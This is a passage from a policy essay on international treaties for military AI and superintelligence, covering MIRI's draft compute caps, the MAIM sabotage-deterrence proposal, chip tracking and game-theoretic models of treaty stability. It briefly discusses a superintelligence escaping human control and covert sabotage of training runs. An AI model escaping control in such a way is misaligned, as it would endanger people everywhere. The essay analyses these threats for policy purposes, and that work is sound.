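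Human Rights Watch also cites the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which had 68 parties by October 2022, and argues that it has strengthened norms against these weapons. But no party to the treaty has nuclear weapons, and the treaty has not removed any warheads. A treaty that binds only willing states therefore seems to have the most effect when the states outside it can manage without the weapon. Autonomous weapons may be closer to nuclear weapons than to mines in this respect, because the American and Chinese armed forces increasingly treat autonomy as central to their plans, whereas a superpower can defend a border without landmines.

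Campaigners would also find it harder to shame a state that used autonomous weapons. A photograph of a bomblet in a field is enough to show that someone used a cluster munition. Stop Killer Robots itself points out that the term "autonomous weapons" covers any weapon set to work in a certain way, rather than a class of object like landmines. The wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person chose its target.

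### A ban on building superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose ideas Draper used in the proposal for a peace treaty, co-founded the institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the institute's draft treaty and defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

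The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the agreement day to day. Other states could join, but any amendment the council approved would bind them immediately, without the consent that an optional protocol requires. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares power more widely. Its council has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority vote.

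Both drafts set the same limits on training. They measure a training run by the number of arithmetical operations that computers perform to produce the model. MIRI's *Summary* gives the current limits:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, and approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
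| More than 10²³, when the run modifies an existing model | Prohibited |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² operations. The ceiling of 10²⁴ is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that many operations for its V3 model in 2024, and OpenAI used more than ten times that many for GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Miotti (2023) had already proposed the same ceiling in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, but left the agency that would enforce it to later negotiations.

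A limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, developers could achieve with 10²² operations what had previously taken 10²⁴. They could then train, without inspection, AI as capable as the systems the treaty originally prohibited. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

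Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the agreement, and could impose sanctions on any such state that seemed to be working towards superintelligence. If that failed, a member could sabotage that state's data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. The others could still attack it later if it resumed dangerous work.

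This part of the draft creates a new danger if a major power stays out. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression, but that promise would not bind a state that never joined. If Russia stayed out, the United States or China might have to decide whether to bomb a data centre in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. The draft requires members to try peaceful measures first except in emergencies, to keep any attack limited and to explain it publicly, but Russia might still retaliate.

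### Why one defector would be enough

The comparison with nuclear weapons explains why MIRI wants such broad coverage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely considered a success, although four states have built nuclear weapons outside it. Each new nuclear power made the world more dangerous, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Scher and colleagues argue that a similar failure with superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", because they think the world could not survive it. A superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten people everywhere, including in countries that had complied with the treaty.

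By one estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States alone stopped AI development, and the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries. An agreement that covered only its members would therefore delay the danger without removing it.

The same reasoning rules out letting states choose which obligations to accept, even if every state joined. Suppose the limits on training, the monitoring of chips and the restrictions on research were three optional protocols. Each would work properly only if states also accepted the other two. A state that accepted the training limits but refused to let others monitor its chips would appear to be cheating, and its rivals might start to cheat too. A state that accepted both but let its researchers publish better algorithms would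 weaken the training limits for everyone, because anyone could use those algorithms.

This argument assumes that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, or at least that the chance is too high to accept. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is alarming, but most respondents put the chance below 10 percent. Someone who thinks that people could control a superintelligence, or recover from its mistakes, has much less reason to accept a treaty that lets its members bomb outsiders.

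### Harm that adds up and harm that comes all at once

The two groups disagree about partial membership mainly because they fear different kinds of harm. If autonomous weapons kill people in proportion to how much armies use them, every state that gives them up saves some lives. The harm from superintelligence depends on whether anybody builds it at all.

As a simplified example, suppose ten states have autonomous weapons and use them equally, and each could also try to build a superintelligence. Assume that members of each treaty comply fully and that states outside it act independently of one another.

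| States that join | Harm from autonomous weapons, compared with no treaty | Chance that someone builds a superintelligence, if each outsider has a 10% chance | The same, if each outsider has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The weapons treaty provides half its benefit if half the states join. Partial membership also reduces the danger from superintelligence if each outsider is unlikely to build it, so the argument that a single defector can defeat a treaty does not always hold. The argument is very strong when each outsider will probably succeed, because even a treaty that nine out of ten states join then reduces the danger only slightly.

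Most states have too few chips to train a leading model, so MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China and then keeps chips away from any state that refuses to join. It does not strictly need every state to join, provided that the coalition can keep each outsider's chance of training such a model close to zero.

The example overstates the benefits of the weapons treaty in one respect, because states outside it might build more weapons to exploit the members' restraint. Some military uses of AI also resemble superintelligence more than landmines, because a single state's refusal to join could leave much of the danger in place. For example, if one nuclear power refused to promise to keep AI out of its launch decisions, one false warning could still start a nuclear war.

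Neither group's treaty would prevent what the other's is meant to prevent. Training software to pick out soldiers in a video takes far less computation than MIRI's limits allow, so armies could continue a drone arms race under its agreement. A treaty on autonomous weapons would let a company train a superintelligence, provided it wasn't used in a weapon.

### The reply that nobody would join

Supporters of optional arrangements answer that a strict treaty has no effect if no country joins it. Their best example is the treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force because its ratification threshold is so demanding. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop AI development. Trump has since rejected global regulation of AI.

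An optional protocol can also bring in states that stay out of a stricter treaty. All five permanent members of the Security Council have accepted the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, but three of them have not joined the mine treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology early, but note that it does not stop anyone from testing such a laser. The major powers gave up little by joining, because the protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently and these states had other ways to disable an enemy.

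The reply does little to weaken the campaign for a weapons treaty, because the campaign does not depend on the major powers joining first. Stop Killer Robots and most supporters of optional protocols agree that willing states should start now. They disagree about whether states should be allowed to join while refusing the central prohibitions. The Mine Ban Treaty, which allows no reservations, suggests that many states will accept a complete ban.

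It is a more serious problem for MIRI, which answers that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a surge of public concern suddenly creates it. History gives this some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, the first crisis could leave no chance to respond, so governments would have to act on some smaller warning.

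MIRI does not expect governments to accept the whole agreement at once, so it accepts voluntary pledges as a first step, but not as a substitute for binding limits. It suggests that the United States and China might begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on power grids and other vital systems. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs, before negotiating limits that each could check. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles a small part of this plan.

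The later steps might take too long. If they took nine years, as the START treaty did, and algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time.

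## The case against seeking a treaty

Some governments reject even the early steps of such a plan. The United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough and that new rules would make them lose a military advantage. Other sceptics think that nobody can yet define what a treaty should limit, or that armies have already adopted too much AI to reverse course. Still others think the great powers will restrain each other by threatening sabotage. These views are independent, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

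### Existing law and military advantage

Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that it would mostly repeat duties that armies already have. Whatever weapon they use, commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions under the laws of war. An officer who releases a drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer breaks the same rule as one who shells a village blindly. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check that a new weapon is lawful before they adopt it. Russia is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons anyway.

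A treaty might also do harm by restricting useful autonomy. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the United States argued that autonomy can protect civilians, for example through munitions that disarm themselves. The American military AI strategy of January 2026 told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts with AI suppliers, which would leave the law as the only limit on military use of a model. The Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's aim of "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components".

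The claim that existing law already forbids every harmful use is in tension with the claim that a treaty would give up a military advantage. A treaty that only repeated existing law would take almost no advantage away from an army. It would do so only where it forbade something that is now lawful, as the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would. A sceptic can answer that even a treaty repeating existing law would put the United States at a disadvantage, because American military lawyers would apply a vague new rule strictly while a rival signed it and carried on in secret. That worry is serious, but it is about checking compliance, and it would apply equally to many treaties that the United States has signed.

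The laws of war also do little to limit two of the dangers that arms control is meant to address, arms races and accidental war. They govern how armies fight, but do not cap the number of autonomous drones a state may build in peacetime or keep AI out of missile warning systems. Someone could accept that existing law protects civilians well enough and still want an agreement to reduce these dangers.

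### How the two governments voted

The General Assembly voted on three resolutions about military AI in December 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* gives the final counts:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118 | 9 | 44 |
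| Lethal autonomous weapons systems | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The first resolution only urged states to keep working on the opportunities and problems of military AI, and set up the three-day exchange in Geneva that the United States later stayed away from. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024, but in the committee vote of November 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing this one, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation called the resolution a step down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology. It added that letting the UN decide how AI develops would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty", according to Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*. The delegation was therefore objecting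 to where the talks might lead, since three days of informal discussion were unlikely to violate sovereignty in themselves.

Russia had opposed the 2024 text too. It has long argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that other forums should not duplicate the work of the CCW's expert group.

The nuclear resolution divided states more deeply. Its first paragraph, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. According to Bjertén and Varella, eight states opposed it in committee: Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Three of these had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have opposed the resolution because it went further than their promise by also asking nuclear powers to publish their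 policies, or because they did not want states without nuclear weapons to tell them how to manage theirs. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) counts the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the main limits on what the resolution can achieve.

The American votes are weaker evidence of a settled view on AI than they appear. In the same session, the United States cast the only vote against two other resolutions, one on disarmament and development and one on environmental norms in disarmament agreements. States had adopted both without a vote in recent years. The United States was partly rejecting the UN's involvement in arms control generally.

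Neither the United States nor Russia had softened its position by late 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome of that November's talks on autonomous weapons partly to their opposition. Other states seem equally settled, since Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports about as much support for what appears to be the 2026 resolution as there was the year before.

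A vote on civilian AI the same month showed that the Russian and American governments object to different things. Russia drafted a resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of AI and, as Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports, left out military uses. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia is evidently willing to let the UN discuss AI as long as the discussion excludes its armed forces. The United States also objects to central control of the technology itself.

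### Too early to define, or too late to stop

The Kroc Institute notes that opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons often call negotiations premature. Russia argued in 2017 that the lack of working examples was the main problem in discussing such weapons, and India has also called a binding treaty premature. They have a point, because these weapons are hard to define usefully. In 2018 China proposed defining unacceptable autonomous weapons as those with five features, including that nobody could stop them once they started and that they would kill indiscriminately. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so states could easily sign a ban on it without changing anything they do. A much broader definition could cover the guns that have defended warships against missiles since around 1980.

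An early ban may also fail once the weapon becomes useful. In 1899 states meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When they met to renew it in 1907, powered aircraft had flown, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign. Bombing from the air was common within a decade.

The opposite objection is that it is too late for a treaty. Israel has used AI to find targets in Gaza, and Russia and Ukraine have reportedly used it to guide drones over long distances. Their armies will not readily give up tools they rely on in a war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the think tank RAND, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe raise a separate problem. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because military and civilian AI are so entangled,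 and often so alike, that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe.

The social scientist David Collingridge described this trap in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology has become too expensive to change. The dilemma does not always hold, because states have managed to ban weapons at both stages. They banned chemical weapons in 1993, long after armies had used them on a huge scale, and by 2023 had destroyed all their declared stocks. They banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. In both cases the major powers thought they could manage without the weapon, which seems to matter more than how early the ban came.

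The two complaints also concern different systems. It may be too early to write detailed rules for a superintelligence and too late to keep target-recognition software out of small drones, while an agreement on nuclear launch orders is still possible. A negotiator who is told that the time is wrong should ask which system the objection is about.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when states cannot tell how close their rivals are to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race could shorten that period, so a treaty that merely slowed everyone down might prolong the danger. Miles Brundage replies in another chapter that speed is itself the danger, because competitors skimp on safety and security. Kreps's case also depends on openness, but governments that believe they are in a race have strong reasons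 to hide what they are doing.

### A deterrent made of sabotage

Other sceptics agree that the race is dangerous but expect fear to restrain it. The best-known version of this argument is Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They predict that if a state comes close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals will disable the project, and that states will hold back because they expect such sabotage. They call this stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attack by either side would also lead to the attacker's destruction.

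Rivals would have a reason to act however the project turned out. If its owner lost control of a superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. If the owner kept control, it might use the system to locate other countries' nuclear submarines or to build a shield against their missiles, and could then dictate terms. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spies read a laboratory's messages and watch its staff and buildings.
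2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil a training run, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs hit data centres or the power plants that serve them.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that a state could not defend a project against all of this. Nothing can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. One deep underground would take three to five times as long to build, and insiders could still betray it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that MAIM already describes the great powers' position, and that states need only recognise it, "without lengthy treaty negotiations".

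*Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. It argues that even a treaty would be ineffective without verification and the threat of force, since each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. MIRI's draft treaty also relies in the end on the threat to bomb data centres. The main difference is that under MIRI's treaty, states would first agree on limits and inspect each other, while under the paper's MAIM regime each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

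To maintain the stalemate, each power would have to know the steps of the escalation ladder and that the others were ready to climb it, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a wider war. States would improve their cyberattacks to avoid using missiles, and would build large data centres far from cities in case someone used missiles anyway. They would let inspectors, or AI systems that reported only their conclusion, confirm that an ordinary commercial data centre was not building something dangerous. They might also fit projects with off-switches under joint control.

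The most revealing condition is an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues take it from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, by which the United States and the Soviet Union kept themselves vulnerable to each other. That binding treaty took more than two years to negotiate, and the United States left it in 2002. An alternative to treaties that needs something like the 1972 treaty to stay stable still faces the difficulty of getting rivals to agree.

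### The separate plan for terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the threat of sabotage to restrain terrorists, who are less predictable than states. They plan instead to deny terrorists access to AI they could misuse, and much of that plan needs no new treaty.

The first part treats advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and every resale or move would have to be reported to the authorities. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. Chips could also estimate their own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, and shut down if they were in the wrong country. They might also need regular electronic permission to keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that none of this would stop all smuggling.

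The second part protects model weights from theft and leaks. Companies would limit access to the few employees who need it, and governments would help them vet staff and warn them about hackers' methods. Developers would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and would filter the models' inputs and outputs. Only a ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist clearly calls for an international agreement.

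Hendrycks and colleagues want this security to stop terrorists and disaffected employees but not the intelligence services of a great power. Keeping out a great power could take years and drive away the Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend, and would make rivals more inclined to attack. The risk in this compromise is that a well-funded criminal may be able to exploit the same weaknesses as a foreign spy. Chip tracking, like the controls in a Security Council resolution, would also do little about cheap drones.

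After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States acted out of self-interest when it paid to help secure Russia's nuclear and chemical materials. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this as a precedent and think China might guard its chips for similar reasons.

### Whether sabotage would prevent a war or start one

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, treats attacks on AI projects as a danger to avert. Mueller mainly argues that stability depends on what leaders believe. If a government wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it, it may attack a project that posed no such threat. Brundage similarly warns that such a government could feel an "imperative to strike first".

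That mistake is easy to make under MAIM because a bid for dominance has no clear beginning. The arrival of a nuclear missile is unmistakable, but a laboratory may let AI do slightly more of its research each month until AI does nearly all of it. A rival may act too late if it waits for proof, or bomb a company that was only training translation software if it acts on suspicion.

Secrecy is a further problem for MAIM. Deterrence requires both sides to know what happened, but the gentlest steps on the escalation ladder work best when they don't. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage because training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. Mueller observes that covert attacks are hard to attribute, and that this weakens any deterrent based on retaliation. If a state blames a software bug for a sabotaged run, it learns nothing about its rival's resolve.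 It may also mistake an ordinary bug for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

Mueller includes hardening and hiding AI facilities among the ways to avert attacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to forgo both. Governments have to choose, and most would probably rather protect a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars than leave it exposed for the sake of stability.

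James Fearon, also writing in the collection, doubts that even AGI could find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one blow, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the targeted state could use decoys, vary its routines or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, a nuclear power could survive a rival's lead in AI, and would have much less reason to risk a war to prevent that lead. The fear of losing control of an AI system would remain, but it would also be a reason for a state to stop its own project.

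History offers MAIM only modest support. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. Iran also had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme before the first Soviet test in 1949, and it considered striking China's programme before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it. Great powers might act differently towards superintelligence if they believed it would be decisive, but a government planning a secret project could reasonably bet that they would not.

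### Agreements the sceptics could accept

Few of these objections rule out every arrangement. The American complaint about sovereignty concerns global control through the UN, and it did not stop Washington from setting up a channel with Beijing for AI incidents. Someone who thinks it too early for permanent rules could accept an agreement that expires after five years, as the balloon ban did. At Geneva, where Russia opposed anything binding, states also discussed voluntary information exchanges, and Klare reports participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

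Agreed signals have a good precedent in the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union, which set out how warships should signal their intentions when they met and banned mock attacks on each other's ships. It did not limit the size of either navy. A similar agreement could have uncrewed vessels signal that nobody is steering them, so that a captain would not mistake a software fault for a deliberate hostile act, and states could join it without giving up any weapons.

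Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a small, optional arrangement among leading states and companies. Its members would try to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, a distinction that arms control now lacks. They could do this through separate hardware or marks that others can verify, for example. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and other lucrative markets.

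The Kroc Institute suggests that states unwilling to sign a treaty could begin with voluntary steps, taken alone or with one rival, including some of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A shared list of what each side would regard as an attack on its AI projects would be a reasonable start, and a hotline would let a government deny responsibility for a failed training run. But under MAIM, a state that had sabotaged the run would also call to deny it.

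## Whether a treaty that states may decline can slow a race

Any optional treaty, including the voluntary exchanges and small clubs that some sceptics could accept, would last only while states found it worthwhile to take part. Economists have studied this problem mainly through pollution, where each country would like the others to cut back while it carries on as before. Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) models treaties that no outside authority enforces. Such a treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

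### Ten equal states

Suppose ten equal states each choose whether to hold back from deploying autonomous weapons. A state that holds back gives up 3.5 units of security, but its restraint adds 1 unit to the security of every state, including itself. The numbers are invented, but the payoffs have the form that Barrett uses. If *z* states hold back, each of them ends up with *z* − 3.5 and each of the others with *z*.

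A state that held back alone would lose 2.5, so none does. Two or three states holding back together would still lose. Four would gain 0.5 each, and their treaty would be stable. If one of them left, the remaining three would each lose 0.5 and would give up too, so the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth state does better by staying out, because it gets 4 from the four members' restraint and would get only 1.5 if it joined.

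An optional treaty can therefore slow this race, because four states hold back that otherwise would not. But the ten states gain only 26 in total, and nearly all of that goes to the six outside the treaty. If all ten held back, they would gain 65, or 6.5 each.

One might expect more states to join if restraint cost less. In this model the opposite happens:

| Cost of restraint to a state | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain from that treaty | Total gain if all ten held back |
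|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When restraint is a small burden, it is worthwhile for two of the ten states even if no others join, and the other eight benefit without taking part. All ten stay in the treaty when restraint is so burdensome that it is barely worthwhile even with full participation, because each state knows that its departure would end the treaty. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can hold all the world's 200 or so countries only when they have little to gain from it.

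States that deal with each other year after year can threaten to resume arming if one of them cheats. In theory, such threats can sustain almost any agreement among patient states, but Barrett objects that the members must be willing to carry them out. Suppose a state cheats and has to make amends by holding back alone for a year while the others arm. In a treaty of four, each of the other three gets a payoff of 1 during that year, which is more than the 0.5 it would get by forgiving the cheat at once. In a treaty of ten, each of the other nine would also get 1 by punishing, but 6.5 by forgiving. They would therefore forgive, and because every member knows this, the threat does not deter cheating.

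### How a treaty could hold more members

The model's result is pessimistic partly because a state that leaves assumes the others will stay if they still gain from the treaty. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), a survey of theories about climate agreements, describes what happens when states look further ahead. Suppose eight of the ten states have joined, and each gains 4.5. A state that left would get 7 if the other seven stayed. But each of those seven would then be tempted to leave too, and states would keep leaving until four remained. The first to leave would end up with 4, less than it had as a member, so it stays if it foresees this. Such foresight supports a treaty of eight but not of ten, because the first state to leave a treaty of ten can count on eight others to stay.

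The fear that if one state leaves a weapons treaty, others will follow is realistic, as the departures from the mine treaty showed. This fear helps keep states in only until one leaves anyway, and then it speeds up the treaty's collapse.

States could also form several separate treaties. If four of the ten have one treaty and another four have a second, all eight members get 4.5. A state that left would end its own group's treaty, but not the other, and would get 4. Two small treaties thus restrain eight states, compared with four under a single treaty. Harstad cites earlier work that reached a similar result for environmental agreements. These results are a reason to let states sort themselves into separate protocols, provided each protocol has the right members to make restraint worthwhile.

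A minimum participation clause addresses the problem more directly. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten states have ratified it, a state that refuses gets nothing, because the other nine are then not bound to restrain themselves. A state that joins gets 6.5 if the others do too. The clause also removes the danger of going first, since no state has to hold back until all have ratified. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study of treaty ratification, identifies uncertainty about what other states will do as the problem that such clauses address.

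The drawback is that any one of the ten can now block the treaty. If one state would lose 11 from restraint instead of 3.5, joining would leave it worse off by 1, and its refusal would deprive each of the others of a gain of 6.5. A clause of this kind has kept the treaty banning nuclear tests from entering into force for decades. The nine willing states could drop the clause, go ahead and gain 5.5 each. But if everyone expects them to do that, even a state that would lose only 3.5 from restraint has a reason to refuse, because it would get 9 outside a treaty of nine and only 6.5 inside a treaty of ten. The clause works only if the willing states can convince the rest that they would prefer no treaty to an incomplete one, even though they would gain from an incomplete one.

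Drafters usually choose something in between. To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A treaty on military AI could similarly require ratification by a few named powers. The CCW allows any twenty states to bring a protocol into force, which does not ensure that the twenty include any state whose restraint matters.

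The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with outsiders, and Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, credits this with bringing nearly every country in. In the example of ten states, once four have joined, any penalty on outsiders above 2.5 would make joining worthwhile for all the rest. Denying AI chips to outsiders, as MIRI proposes, might be such a penalty. Barrett warns that trade sanctions often hurt the countries that impose them, and that they were believable over ozone largely because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. A medium-sized state that buys all its chips abroad would take the threat of losing them seriously, but the threat would have much less effect on a power that makes its own.

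### When some states matter more, or want to be ahead

Real states are unequal, and this can make a small treaty more valuable. Suppose two of the ten are great powers. Restraint by either one is worth 4 to every state and costs the power itself 7. Restraint by any of the other eight is worth only 0.25 to every state and costs that state 0.5. The two great powers would each gain 1 from a treaty with each other, and neither would leave, because the other would then stop restraining itself too. Their treaty would supply four-fifths of the safety that restraint by all ten could provide. A treaty among the eight small states would have more parties but could supply at most the remaining fifth.

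Harstad notes that differences in what countries want also often make the stable group smaller, and that very unequal countries may need payments to bring them together. Money is unlikely to persuade the United States or China, so any payment would probably be a concession on something else, such as trade or missile defence.

The model changes more if states want to be stronger than their rivals. Pollution is a poor guide here, because a country that cuts its emissions doesn't usually fear that a neighbour will gain a military advantage by continuing to pollute. Suppose a state that holds back loses a further 0.5 for each rival that does not, and the rival gains the same amount. Four members would now each lose a further 3 to the six outsiders, and their treaty would fail. The smallest group that could gain from restraint would rise to six.

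If each armed rival took away 6 instead of 0.5, even nine members would be worse off than with no treaty, so the treaty would work only if every state joined. This is close to what MIRI fears about a single defector and superintelligence. Such a treaty would be very stable in one sense, because no state could leave openly and expect the others to carry on. But a state that cheated in secret would be ahead of nine unarmed rivals, and would get 63 until they found out, compared with 6.5 for honest membership.

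### Whether military AI needs every major power

*Global, selective, or both?* argues that cooperation on military AI must include every state, or at least all the major military powers. This is part of its plan for differentiated cooperation, in which states choose the members to suit the problem. Cooperation counts as global if it includes all the main AI powers, and as selective if at least one is missing. Selective cooperation suits alliance building. It is also useful for promoting norms, because a rule against abusive uses of AI protects the people it covers even if other countries reject it. An arms race is different, because one country's AI weapons give its rivals a reason to build their own.

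States already combine a broad nuclear treaty with narrower arrangements. Almost all of them belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while smaller groups coordinate export controls or stop suspicious shipments. For AI, states might combine a treaty on AI weapons among the major powers with narrower agreements on other subjects, so that a dispute over one would not delay the others.

The argument rests on theories of international relations, because states have cooperated too little on AI to provide much evidence. The paper describes truly global cooperation as the only kind that works for military AI, but its summary table appears to rate selective cooperation as somewhat useful. The example of ten states suggests how both could be right. A partial treaty still helps its members if each outsider can do them only a little harm, but not if one outsider can do them great harm. A state might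 tolerate a neighbour with better software for sorting satellite images but not one with a large force of drones that keep attacking when their radio links fail.

Slowing a regional arms race may not require all the major powers to join a treaty. Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's facilities, years before either joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither needed the United States or the Soviet Union to disarm first, because each was mainly worried about the other. Two neighbours could similarly agree to limit autonomous drones along their border. This would be harder for India and Pakistan, because India also compares its military strength with China's, and China compares its own with that of the United States.

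### What high compliance can hide

Supporters of treaties often point out that states generally comply with them. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, concluded from this record that punishment matters little. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or changes beyond a government's control, so they favored clarifying the rules and helping states follow them.

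Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, offered the less encouraging explanation that states may comply so well with treaties because they mostly choose to sign ones that require little of them. Social scientists call this a selection problem. To illustrate it, they imagined a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She hears equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier music.

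States can easily comply with a limit that sits above their own plans, so Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Several famous arms agreements were shallow by this standard. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons froze American and Soviet launchers for long-range land-based missiles at about their existing numbers, but let both sides add missiles on submarines. The second strategic arms treaty, signed in 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent by 1985.

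Deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger threats of retaliation. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. A treaty that cut tariffs by 5 percent would hold if each country expected two rounds of retaliation for cheating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

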